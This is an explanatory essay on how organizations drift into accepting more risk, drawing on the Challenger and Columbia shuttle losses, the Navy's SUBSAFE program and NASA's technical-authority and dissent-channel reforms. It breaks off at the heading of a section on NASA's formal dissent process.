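# Institutional remedies for incremental drift in accepted risk, and how well they have worked

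## How organizations come to accept more risk, and the four remedies

Incremental drift is a gradual increase in the risk an organization accepts, in which each step looks small compared with the last. It appears in organizations that run hazardous equipment under financial and time pressure. For example, a part may wear in a way its designers had ruled out, and when nothing bad happens, engineers record the wear as tolerable. A year later, they accept somewhat more wear on the basis of the earlier case. The organization can end up accepting a hazard that the same people would have refused at the outset.

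In safety engineering, an accepted risk is a known hazard that someone with authority has agreed to live with, and a waiver is formal permission to operate without meeting a stated requirement. Neither is improper in itself, because complicated machines rarely meet every requirement and someone has to decide which shortfalls matter.

After an accident, organizations tend to adopt some mix of four remedies: an independent technical authority, a channel for dissent, a periodic review of accepted risk, and a safety board outside the organization. The losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 show in detail the problem these remedies are meant to solve, because investigators reconstructed both histories almost flight by flight. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan treats both losses as the outcome of one process, which she calls normalization of deviance.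 When repeated departures from a standard cause no harm, they come to look normal to the people who work with them.

### The O-rings

Each of the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases, the second as a backup to the first. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected that hot gas from the motor would never touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986 how they came to abandon that expectation.

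In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. An open joint could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged unacceptable. He drafted two memos saying so, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, but the investigators found no reply to them.

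On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch, and nobody reported it to the top-level review that cleared the third flight. By December 1982 Marshall's managers had conceded that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Program rules required redundancy, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The people approving flights still believed the joint had two reliable seals. Glynn Lunney, the shuttle program manager who had a part in the waiver, later testified that he had expected both to work most of the time.

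After a flight in February 1984 eroded two more O-rings, Thiokol argued from its calculations that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and from a laboratory test that a ring missing 0.095 inch would still hold pressure. The difference, roughly 5 percent, became the safety margin, although the original tolerance for erosion had been zero. Headquarters approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

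Meanwhile, one of the safety checks was making the damage more common. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, which blew holes in the protective putty. Hot gas could later reach the rings through these holes in a narrow jet. As technicians raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring trouble rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent. Engineers at both organizations understood the connection but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that did not seal at all.

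In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, gas got past primary rings and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol judged that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a concern had been cut to a one-page chart that omitted temperature by the time it reached the top-level review. In April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which formally bars flight until someone resolves the problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived it for all six later flights. He agreed before the Presidential Commission that his criteria for flight had risen as experience of erosion grew. On January 28, 1986, with the joint at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit,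 the seals between the two lower segments of Challenger's right booster failed, and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission and the other investigating agencies agreed that the seal failure caused the accident.

On the type of joint that eventually failed, the deepest erosion found on any recovered booster was the first, in 1981. The damage did not steadily deepen, although people often tell the story that way. Instead, managers came to tolerate, within a limit, erosion that had once been unthinkable. When erosion in a different joint exceeded the limit, they explained the case away as a fault of the leak test and kept flying.

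### The foam

The shuttle's external tank held supercooled propellant and was covered in insulating foam. The original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, and the orbiter's heat-shield tiles had to withstand only very light impacts, below 0.006 foot-pounds. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the later history of the problem.

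In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near where the orbiter attaches to the tank that was shaped by hand. NASA logged an In-Flight Anomaly, a category that required a named office to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles, and did not mention correcting the foam loss itself in their flight-readiness papers. After that, it was easy to see foam loss as a maintenance issue to handle between flights.

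A larger piece of foam came off in 1992 and caused the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. One office closed its file by calling the damage an accepted risk, which acknowledged a threat, while another said the foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA's definition of an accepted risk also required that the circumstances be unlikely to recur, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later reviewed the imagery and found foam losses from the left ramp on about one flight in ten. By 1993 engineers were closing foam anomalies as "in-family", meaning within past experience. After a bad episode in 1997, they spent nine missions testing fixes to another area of foam, then declared that shedding had fallen to an acceptable level, which was the level the program had tolerated before.

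In October 2002 foam broke off the ramp again and gouged a booster. The photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss it noticed. The program's managers declined. They asked the tank project to find the cause, but set the deadline after the next launch and then let it slip past the launch after that. The case for flying was that more than a hundred tanks had flown without serious damage to an orbiter and that foam loss was no more likely than before. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight, but it left out several of the known losses. Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. Foam from the same ramp struck its wing, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry with seven people aboard.

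Accounts differ on when this second slide began. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes engineers who were extremely worried about debris early on and became less worried over successive landings. Vaughan places the start before the first launch, because planners had already budgeted for replacing damaged tiles as routine maintenance. If she is right, the foam case is better described as a standard that nobody ever enforced than as one that eroded. She also notes that worried engineers wrote a series of memoranda about the O-rings, but nothing comparable about the foam before Columbia's last flight.

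### Why the steps go unnoticed, and why they tend one way

NASA did stop flying for hazards it recognized as clear, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, so recklessness is a poor explanation for either history. Vaughan puts more weight on the pattern in which information arrived. Some signals were mixed, as when a flight with damage was followed by one without, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak because the circumstances looked too unusual to repeat. And some became so routine that engineers took their regularity as a sign that they understood the machine. Each decision to fly also set a precedent. Newcomers learned it along with the job, and people who had defended it in public found it harder to reverse.

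She adds two conditions that kept the pattern going. One is a culture of production, in which people come to see meeting the schedule as part of doing good work. The other is what she calls structural secrecy. Senior managers and safety staff knew about the erosion and the foam, but they relied on the project engineers' analysis, so each higher review mostly approved the judgment below it.

This account works backward from disasters, a limit that Vaughan partly concedes. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and presumably many of those that NASA accepted were harmless. Normalization describes how an organization comes to accept a dangerous anomaly, but engineers cannot use it alone to identify which anomaly is dangerous.

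In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) offered an explanation for why small changes in practice add up to greater risk rather than cancel out, after decades of research on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He pictured work as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, unbearable workload and accidents. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and he compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. But management pushes work away from the economic boundary and staff drift away from the workload boundary, so practice as a whole moves toward the accident boundary.

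People usually feel cost and effort every day, but they may not notice the limit of safe operation until they cross it. Rasmussen argued that layered defences make this worse. When a plant has several independent protections, breaching one has no visible effect, so each can decay unnoticed while the others hold. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra passengers and cargo had reduced the ship's stability, while a change of port and time pressure had altered how the crew docked. Different departments made these choices, each sensible from that department's point of view, and none could see how they combined.

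Vaughan's account already includes production pressure. Rasmussen adds a direction to the drift and describes a kind that needs no decision, in which practice migrates without anyone reviewing an anomaly and signing for it. In his model, a safety campaign works only as long as it keeps countering the pressure toward the boundary of safe operation, and workers may use up a wider margin by adapting to it. He thought it more promising to make the boundary explicit and visible to the people near it. However, the model is a sketch. Rasmussen gives no way to measure the pressure or the distance left to the boundary, and he relies largely on accident reports, which again means cases that ended badly.

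### A worked example

Suppose a team inspects a seal with an original wear limit of 1 millimetre, and approves any wear up to 10 percent deeper than the deepest it has approved before. The team accepts up to 1.1 millimetres of wear after one step, 1.21 after two, and 1.1ⁿ after *n* steps, which is 2.6 millimetres after 10 steps and 6.7 after 20. At each step, the reviewer could truthfully report that the limit had risen by only a tenth.

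A limit fixed at the original standard stops this drift at the first step, because any request to exceed 1 millimetre is refused. Even a fixed allowance of 10 percent over the original would stop it at the second step. Actual histories are less regular, as the O-rings show, but comparing each case with the last accepted one causes drift in them too.

Enforcing a fixed limit can halt operations. A strict rule of zero erosion would have grounded the shuttle after its second flight, and a strict rule of no debris would have grounded it after its first. NASA would then have had to redesign the hardware or openly rewrite the requirement. Rewriting is sometimes right, because the original standard may be a cautious guess that later testing shows to be too strict. But someone then has to justify the whole change, from 1 millimetre to 6.7, rather than only the last tenth of it.

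### The four remedies

An independent technical authority is a person or office that owns the technical requirements and alone may waive them. It is independent if the people responsible for cost and schedule do not control it. This remedy changes who may relax a rule. Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready to launch, and he also imposed the constraint and waived it. The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA take that power away from its program managers.

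Relaxing a rule is easier when nobody objects. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring trouble, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their own management had reversed its position. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had wanted to stop shipping motors until someone fixed the seals. When asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." A dissent channel is a set procedure for taking a disagreement to a decision-maker above the level where it arose and requiring an answer. It only helps if someone objects, and few people objected during the long history of foam loss before Columbia's last flight.

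Periodic review, or re-baselining, means judging accepted risks afresh, and it targets the standard they are compared against. NASA held a four-tiered review before every launch, but Mulloy described his part in it as checking whether the latest damage lay within the experience base. That check used current practice as the standard, just as the 10 percent rule does. Reviewers using the original standard in 1985 would have asked why hot gas was reaching the rings at all.

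An external safety board reviews an organization's safety from outside its chain of command and reports to someone else. Its members have not absorbed the organization's precedents. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and the Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch. Vaughan observes that the outside safety panel NASA had in the shuttle years was independent but inspected only at long intervals, and that safety reviewers seldom heard of a problem unless NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

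## Giving an independent authority control of technical requirements

A manager who has to launch on schedule and within budget always has a reason to relax any requirement that would delay the launch or raise its cost. An independent technical authority, rather than the manager, decides whether to relax a requirement.

An organization that wants such an authority has six things to do:

1. Write requirements that an inspector can check. "The joint must hold 300 pounds per square inch for ten minutes" is one, and "the joint must be safe" is not.
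2. Name the person or office that owns each requirement, so that nobody doubts who may interpret or change it.
3. Keep that owner outside the chain of command responsible for cost and schedule.
4. Pay the owner from a budget that project managers do not control.
5. Send auditors to compare the work, and the records of the work, with the requirements.
6. Route every request for a waiver to the owner, who decides it and records the reasons.

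Independence removes one motive for drift, but it does not by itself give the reviewer a better standard of comparison. In the earlier example of a seal with a 1-millimetre wear limit, the team approved its own 10 percent increases. With a technical authority, the team would have to persuade an engineer who gains nothing from staying on schedule, and she would probably refuse more often. But if she also compares each request with the last one she granted, ten approved increases would still raise the limit to 2.6 millimetres.

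### How the Navy's submarine program works

The US Navy has run a system of this kind for its submarines since 1963, and NASA later tried to copy it. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the accident. Sullivan's office had the final say on submarine safety requirements. The Navy does not know the exact cause but believes one or more brazed pipe joints gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have blown the water out of the ballast tanks.

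Thresher had about 3,000 of these joints. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent fell below standard, which suggests the whole boat had more than 400 bad joints. The yard therefore had evidence of the hazard before the dive.

The Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. Its narrow purpose is to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine stays watertight and can recover if it floods. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE did not cover even the success of the submarine's mission. Engineers draw a boundary around the structures, systems and components that matter for flooding and recovery, and record it in a set of books for each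 submarine, so someone about to work on a valve can look up whether the strict rules apply to it.

SUBSAFE is probably strict in part because its scope is narrow. An organization can insist on full compliance more easily for a limited list of parts than for everything aboard. The narrow scope also means that SUBSAFE does not protect against hazards outside its boundary.

To certify a submarine, the Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence. Workers make these records as they do the job, such as weld forms, pressure-test results and assembly records, and sign them to certify that the work met the requirements. Without them, the Navy has no basis for certification, however good the work was and whoever did it. This places the burden of proof on those who want to sail. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, NASA's managers refused to request pictures of the damaged wing,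 and engineers then had to prove there was a danger without them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described this as an inverted burden of proof.

Certification covers design, material, fabrication and testing. When a shipyard finishes a new submarine or a major overhaul, the program manager works through a checklist and collects the records, which the technical authority and the SUBSAFE office review. The program manager then presents the package to a senior certifying official with representatives of both offices present. Any participant who sees a problem can halt the process until the problem is resolved, and the official must hear and settle dissenting opinions. Approval permits only sea trials, and a second review follows before the submarine may operate without restriction.

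Maintenance could compromise a certified system, so anyone who opens one must follow a procedure called re-entry control. It sets out in advance the work to be done and the standard it must meet, and the people who authorize, perform and certify the job each sign for it. The Navy also schedules inspections throughout a submarine's life to catch wear and corrosion, and headquarters tracks whether crews and shipyards carry them out on time.

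SUBSAFE has two main kinds of audit. In a certification audit, auditors check a planned sample of one submarine's records and installed equipment before the submarine goes to sea. In a functional audit, they review an organization's policies and practices and watch work in progress to see whether the organization can produce certifiable work. Functional audits cover shipyards, contractors, the fleet and Navy headquarters. Having both kinds is useful because a yard with deteriorating practices may still deliver acceptable submarines for a while, and auditors who looked only at finished submarines would learn of the problem late.

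Every year the Navy also trains its submarine workforce on the loss of Thresher. Trainees watch a video about the sinking and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while an instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. The training addresses the problem that when a safety program succeeds, newcomers may never have seen the kind of accident its rules prevent.

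### The three-way split

Naval Sea Systems Command, the part of the Navy that buys and maintains ships, divides responsibility for SUBSAFE among three offices. Program managers build and maintain the submarines and manage cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides on departures from them. A safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits compliance. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a retired rear admiral's briefing to the federal board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, shows these roles as a triangle around the official who certifies the submarine.

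Keeping the technical authority separate from the auditor prevents one office from auditing its own waivers. The two also catch different errors. The technical authority can judge whether a thinner weld would hold, while the auditor checks whether the yard made the weld that its paperwork describes.

The Navy assigns technical authority to named experts. Each holds a warrant, which is formal authority over a defined technical area, and is accountable for decisions within it. Before approving a waiver, a warrant holder must identify the risk and discuss it with the program manager and the safety office. Sullivan described waivers as exceptions, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE granted few of them, whereas NASA waived its requirements more easily. Part of the reason may be that the Navy's requirements were achievable. If an organization writes rules that its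 hardware cannot meet, it will need waivers to operate, and people will get used to signing them.

The Navy changed the original certification criterion 37 times in 11 years before codifying it in a manual in 1974, and it later redrew the boundary as submarines became better at recovering from flooding. A standing committee of admirals and senior civilians approves or rejects such changes. This gives engineers a legitimate way to correct a bad requirement, and approved changes apply openly to every submarine.

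The separation has limits. Program managers also sit on that committee, and the safety office and some of the technical experts work in the same directorate as the admiral who certifies overhauled submarines. No program manager controls the technical authority or the auditors, but they are still under the Navy's command.

### SUBSAFE's record and its lapses

When Sullivan testified, the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. USS Scorpion, lost in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, was not certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that the program would not have addressed. If so, the loss is not evidence for or against SUBSAFE's methods, but it does show that the Navy still had uncertified submarines at sea five years after losing Thresher. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy limited a submarine's depth and maneuvers until it had recertified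 the boat.

In 1984 the command ordered an evaluation of the whole SUBSAFE program, and in September 1985 it made the safety and quality assurance office an independent organization. The new office's auditors found discrepancies in certified systems, and a number of SUBSAFE components failed in service. The Navy's chief engineer then sent a group of senior experts to examine the program at submarine facilities, and the loss of Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. They found that past success had led to complacency, that people had become lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration, and that standards had begun to be treated as goals rather than requirements.

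So SUBSAFE drifted in the way it was created to prevent about two decades after it began, even though it had written requirements, certification and audits throughout. The Navy caught the decline without losing a submarine, which counts in the program's favor, although some of the warnings came from equipment that had already failed. The Navy did not create the independent audit office that outsiders later admired until it corrected this decline, so the program NASA set out to copy in 2003 was a revised version of SUBSAFE.

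The audits also missed a fraud that lasted much longer. According to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), a foundry in Tacoma supplied castings for submarine hulls for 30 years, and many of them had failed laboratory tests. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified the results to hide the failures. The Justice Department counted more than 200 falsified productions of steel. Johnson, in the Associated Press story *Metallurgist gets 2.5 years for faking tests on sub parts*, dated the fraud from 1985 to 2017 and reported that it involved about half of the steel the foundry made for the Navy. The fraud affected 30 submarines, and the Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk.

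This failure concerned SUBSAFE's main purpose, which is to assure a watertight hull. It exposed a weakness in objective quality evidence, which is reliable only if the person filling in the form is honest. An auditor who checks that each casting has a signed certificate will accept a false one. Retesting a sample of the metal in another laboratory gives better protection, because the person signing knows that someone may repeat the measurement.

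Staffing is another weak point. Sullivan told Congress that the command had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 but had a net gain of only 300, and that continued cuts made him worry about its ability to oversee submarine work in the near future. A technical authority without enough engineers would have to rely on the contractor's analysis, even if it were formally independent.

### NASA's safety office after Challenger

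NASA had tried separate safety offices before. Congress required them after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the programs they reviewed helped pay for them. After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission recommended an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programs.

In July 1986 NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, created a headquarters Office of Safety, Reliability, and Quality Assurance and simultaneously abolished the post of chief engineer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged that this did not meet the Rogers Commission's intent. The head of the new office set policy and gave advice but had no direct authority over safety work, and the safety staff at NASA's field centers still depended on the programs and centers for money.

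In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". The safety offices at the field centers got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. The auditors recommended funding the offices centrally, but NASA never did. In 1999 a team that NASA had chartered after several close calls found that the agency's safety organization was not independent enough, and said that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk.

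By then NASA had also weakened its own ability to check for problems. From 1996 it moved most shuttle operations to a single contractor and shifted from what it called "oversight" to "insight". It relied more on reviews and metrics and less on direct inspections, dropping tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and the agency came to depend on its contractors to find and track problems.

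In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found NASA's safety organization less vigorous than it had expected. NASA officials had said in their first briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. But shuttle managers bought safety services from the field centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it received. The program manager had a safety staff of one. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at critical points in the safety process. He also organized the safety review before each launch on behalf of headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

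During Columbia's last flight, safety staff sat in the meetings about the foam strike and said very little. The investigators attributed this more to the organization's structure than to timidity. Safety staff had neither the money nor the engineers to do their own analysis, so they could only approve what the program presented or argue against people who almost always had more information.

For 17 years, NASA had a safety office at headquarters that signed the certificate for every launch but did not control the technical requirements. The shuttle program still had authority over those requirements and waivers to them, along with schedule and cost.

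### What the Columbia board recommended

Before writing its recommendations, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied SUBSAFE and two other organizations. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, gives its director a term of at least eight years. It also records the reasoning behind every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to change one can find out why it exists. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, checks rockets for the Air Force from design onward and sends a formal letter when it has verified that a vehicle is ready to launch. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9 percent for rockets checked this way, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. It credited the checking, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the age of the designs or their funding.

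The investigators concluded that in all these organizations, technical and safety engineers controlled how requirements were set and waived, with a voice equal to the program manager's and independent of it. They recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority with sole power to waive technical standards. The authority would also run the hazard-reporting systems, analyze trends and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own budget and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

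The new authority would decide what counted as an anomaly. Had it existed in October 2002, the program's managers could not have declined to log that month's foam loss as one. If an authority controls waivers but not how problems are classified, the hard cases may never reach it.

### The Independent Technical Authority

NASA responded with the Independent Technical Authority, set out in policy documents dated July 2005. The administrator delegated authority over technical requirements to the chief engineer, a post that NASA had by then restored. The chief engineer gave warrants to individual experts, a practice the Navy already used. Some warrants covered a system, such as the orbiter or the shuttle's propulsion, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders set technical standards in their area, approved or refused departures from them, and stated their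 position at flight readiness reviews. They could not report to a program manager or be paid from a program's budget.

NASA described the arrangement as a virtual organization. Warrant holders had no department of their own, and each relied on a network of "trusted agents" around the agency to collect and analyze data, charging the time to a central fund. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, whose experts could take on urgent technical problems.

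The design fell short of the board's recommendation in at least two ways. A warrant holder had equal standing with a program manager only on questions of human safety, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters. The authority was therefore not the sole grantor of waivers, because a senior official who was also worried about the schedule might settle the dispute. The chief engineer set the budget of the central fund, but the policy made the heads of NASA's mission directorates, who also oversaw the programs, responsible for providing the money. The fund protected a warrant holder from an individual program manager, but less clearly from the directorate heads.

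The arrangement did not last long. Michael Griffin became NASA administrator in 2005. After the first shuttle flight since the Columbia accident, which took place that summer, he and the chief engineer redirected the arrangement. By the spring of 2006 NASA was phasing out both kinds of warrant and moving technical authority into the existing engineering directorates at its field centers.

### NASA's reasons, and the case against them

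Griffin set out his view in two emails to NASA's staff in April and May 2006. He kept the principle that a program manager may not change the technical requirements for safe operation. Designated engineers would control those requirements, and they would report through the directors of the field centers. Their chain of command would meet the program's only at the administrator's office. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager would certify that the vehicle met them, and the safety office would certify that the program manager had complied. These are the same three roles as in SUBSAFE.

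NASA gave several reasons for dropping the warrants. Moving authority to the engineering directorates gave it to the people who did the technical work and to an experienced chief engineer on each project. Each requirement would belong to an organization instead of one person with a borrowed network, and NASA expected this to make clear who was responsible. Griffin was also concerned about engineers overreaching. He wrote that some seemed to believe they owned every requirement, including what a mission should achieve, and he assigned decisions about what missions should achieve to the program side. NASA also thought its technical expertise had become too thin, so it created posts for senior specialists, called Technical Fellows, in about two dozen disciplines, with pay comparable to that of executives. The fellows would advise and set standards but would not exercise technical authority.

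The Navy's example gives this reasoning some support. SUBSAFE's technical authority is also a permanent engineering organization with its own staff. A warrant holder who has to borrow analysts may be formally independent but unable to check a program's claims. In this respect, NASA's second arrangement resembled the Navy's more than its first did.

The objections start from the history that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had described three years earlier, when it criticized NASA for placing quality inspectors inside the division at Kennedy Space Center that prepared shuttles for flight. The board's concern was that the inspectors might become too familiar with the work they inspected. An engineering directorate that designs a component and then rules on a waiver for it is in a similar position. Its engineers know the hardware best, but they may find it hard to say that their own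 design is inadequate.

Funding can also undermine the engineers' independence. Griffin's emails gave them a separate chain of command, but the board had traced much of the safety staff's weakness to who paid them. If a program supplies most of a directorate's work, the directorate has an interest in keeping that program satisfied, regardless of who reviews its engineers' performance. Field center directors also want programs to send work to their centers. Central funding would reduce this pressure, but it would make the engineers more remote from the projects they judge.

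The change also weakened accountability at NASA in one respect. A warrant had named one person who had to answer for a decision, as the Navy's warrants still did. When an organization owns a requirement, a doubtful waiver can pass through several people without any of them feeling responsible for it. NASA expected the new system to make responsibility clearer, and it is hard to say in the abstract which effect would be stronger.

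The episode offers little evidence about which design works better, because the warrant system ended before anyone could learn much from it. NASA had created the system by internal policy in response to an accident investigation, and a new administrator with a different theory of management easily replaced it within about a year. Naval Reactors guards against such reversals by giving its director a long term in office.

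### Today's arrangement

NASA's current rules broadly keep the 2006 division. Engineering authority runs through the field centers, the safety offices hold authority over their own requirements, and NASA has added a separate authority for health and medical matters. An engineer who disagrees with a program manager can take the dispute up a chain of command that the program does not control.

The main strain now comes from how NASA buys spacecraft. When the agency designed its own vehicles, its engineers wrote the detailed requirements. Under a fixed-price contract for a service, the company makes more of the design decisions, and NASA's engineers may see less of the evidence. In its annual report for 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, concluded that early fixed-price contracts for developing crewed spacecraft had blurred responsibilities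 and reduced NASA's ability to oversee the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). One of these spacecraft was Boeing's Starliner. NASA later classified its 2024 crewed test flight as a mishap of the most serious type.

The panel's four principles were that technical authority should have guaranteed independence from cost and schedule pressure, apply standards consistently across programs, have adequate resources, and have the sustained commitment of NASA's leaders.

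Each principle matches a failure in the agency's past. Shuttle managers funded the safety staff who checked their work, which compromised independence. Standards become inconsistent if a contractor's vehicle faces lighter scrutiny than one NASA designed. Resources shrank in the 1990s as NASA lost inspections and engineers, and the warrant system depended on the commitment of a leader who soon left. But the principles are less specific than the 2003 recommendation. As Military & Aerospace Electronics summarizes them, they do not include sole power over waivers or the right to decide what counts as an anomaly. NASA could claim to meet all four principles and still leave both decisions to program managers.

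Resources look like the most pressing of the four. SpaceQ, covering the same report, says that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, and that the panel fears the loss of the technical oversight that moon missions need. According to NASA, Administrator Jared Isaacman responded that the agency would rebuild core skills, partly by converting contractor jobs to civil service jobs, and would reconsider when to build a vehicle, buy one or purchase a service.

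In June 2026 a member of the panel reported that NASA had since revised the governance of its commercial crew program to clarify roles during a mission (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026). NASA had also set up a team to ensure that a complete plan for requalifying Starliner's propulsion system was in place before the next flight. Clearer roles help, but they matter less than whether an engineer can refuse a waiver without being overruled.

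### Signs that an authority has become nominal

A technical authority can keep its title and continue to sign the launch certificate long after program managers have gone back to making the decisions themselves. An organization chart does not reliably show whether this has happened. NASA's chart included a safety office at headquarters throughout the years before the Columbia accident.

Waivers give an early indication of whether anyone controls the requirements. By 2003, Shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and crew had 3,233 waivers, more than 36 percent of which had not been reviewed in ten years. Leaving waivers unreviewed for that long suggests that no one is acting as the owner of the requirements, whereas a large number of waivers may only mean that the requirements are unrealistic. It also matters who classifies new problems, because a project team that decides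 what counts as an anomaly can keep a problem from reaching the authority.

Another sign of a weak check is that the people under review pay the reviewers, or that one person holds posts on both sides. The shuttle's safety organization had both faults. These arrangements often begin for sensible reasons, since the program has money and there are few experts, so they can persist even though nobody intended to weaken the check.

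The authority may also be unable to gather its own evidence. If its engineers cannot order a test, examine the hardware or run their own calculation, they can only comment on the project's analysis. In the Tacoma case the Navy had requirements and paperwork but needed an independent measurement of the steel. It is also a warning sign when the authority accepts a manager's argument that a part has always worked before in place of a test result, because the requirement has then begun to turn into a goal.

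An authority that has not refused a waiver or delayed a launch in years may be overseeing people who comply so well that it has had no reason to, or it may have learned that refusing is useless. One way to tell is to look at the last few times its engineers objected and see whether the project changed its plans or a senior manager overruled them.

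## Getting dissent to the person who decides

A technical authority can refuse a waiver only if it learns that something is wrong. Before the Challenger accident, engineers knew about O-ring damage that never came up in the reviews where senior managers cleared the next flight. A dissent channel is supposed to let engineers report such problems to the people who decide, even when the managers in between disagree.

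*Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), compares dissent channels at six US agencies and distinguishes those that only pass a disagreement on from those that settle it. The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, is of the first kind. Diplomats can write straight to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff and usually get a reply within 60 days, but nobody has to investigate the complaint or engage with its arguments. The channels at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) end in a decision. They take longer, but POGO judged them much more likely to produce an identifiable change.

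### Choices in designing a channel

Most channels are voluntary, and using one can hurt a person's standing with colleagues, who may see a formal objection as going over the boss's head. An organization can make objecting easier by asking everyone for a position, so that the objector is only answering a question. NASA does some of this before a launch, when senior safety, engineering and medical managers each concur or decline to concur in the decision to fly. However, people who are asked to sign repeatedly can start doing so out of habit.

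Anonymity protects the objector but makes a technical dispute harder to settle, since reviewers need to ask questions and the objector needs to answer their rebuttals. As a compromise, the NRC has a manager, called a surrogate, pass messages between the reviewers and an employee whose name they do not know. But in a small group of specialists, colleagues may recognize the employee from the argument.

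Organizations must also decide whether work stops while someone considers an objection. In the Navy's SUBSAFE program, any participant in a certification can halt it until the problem is resolved. NASA's rules for dissent contain no automatic stop. An automatic stop gives every objector a temporary veto, and managers who fear the delay may pressure people not to file. A channel without one needs a fast route for urgent cases, because the launch can take place before the objection is answered.

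Objections also need to reach someone senior to everyone whose schedule depends on the disputed decision, and that person has to answer by a known date. The answer may come too late to be useful if the deadline is long, but a very short deadline makes it easier to dismiss a complicated objection without checking it.

Nearly every organization with a dissent channel forbids reprisal, but the ban is hard to enforce because a poor assignment or a missed promotion rarely comes with a stated reason. In 1978 a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for using the Dissent Channel. The board removed several poor ratings from his file, but he had already been pushed into retirement, and the ambassador stayed in office another three years. The federal Office of Special Counsel told the Project On Government Oversight that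 nobody had yet tested whether whistleblower law protects employees who use a dissent channel.

### NASA's formal dissent process

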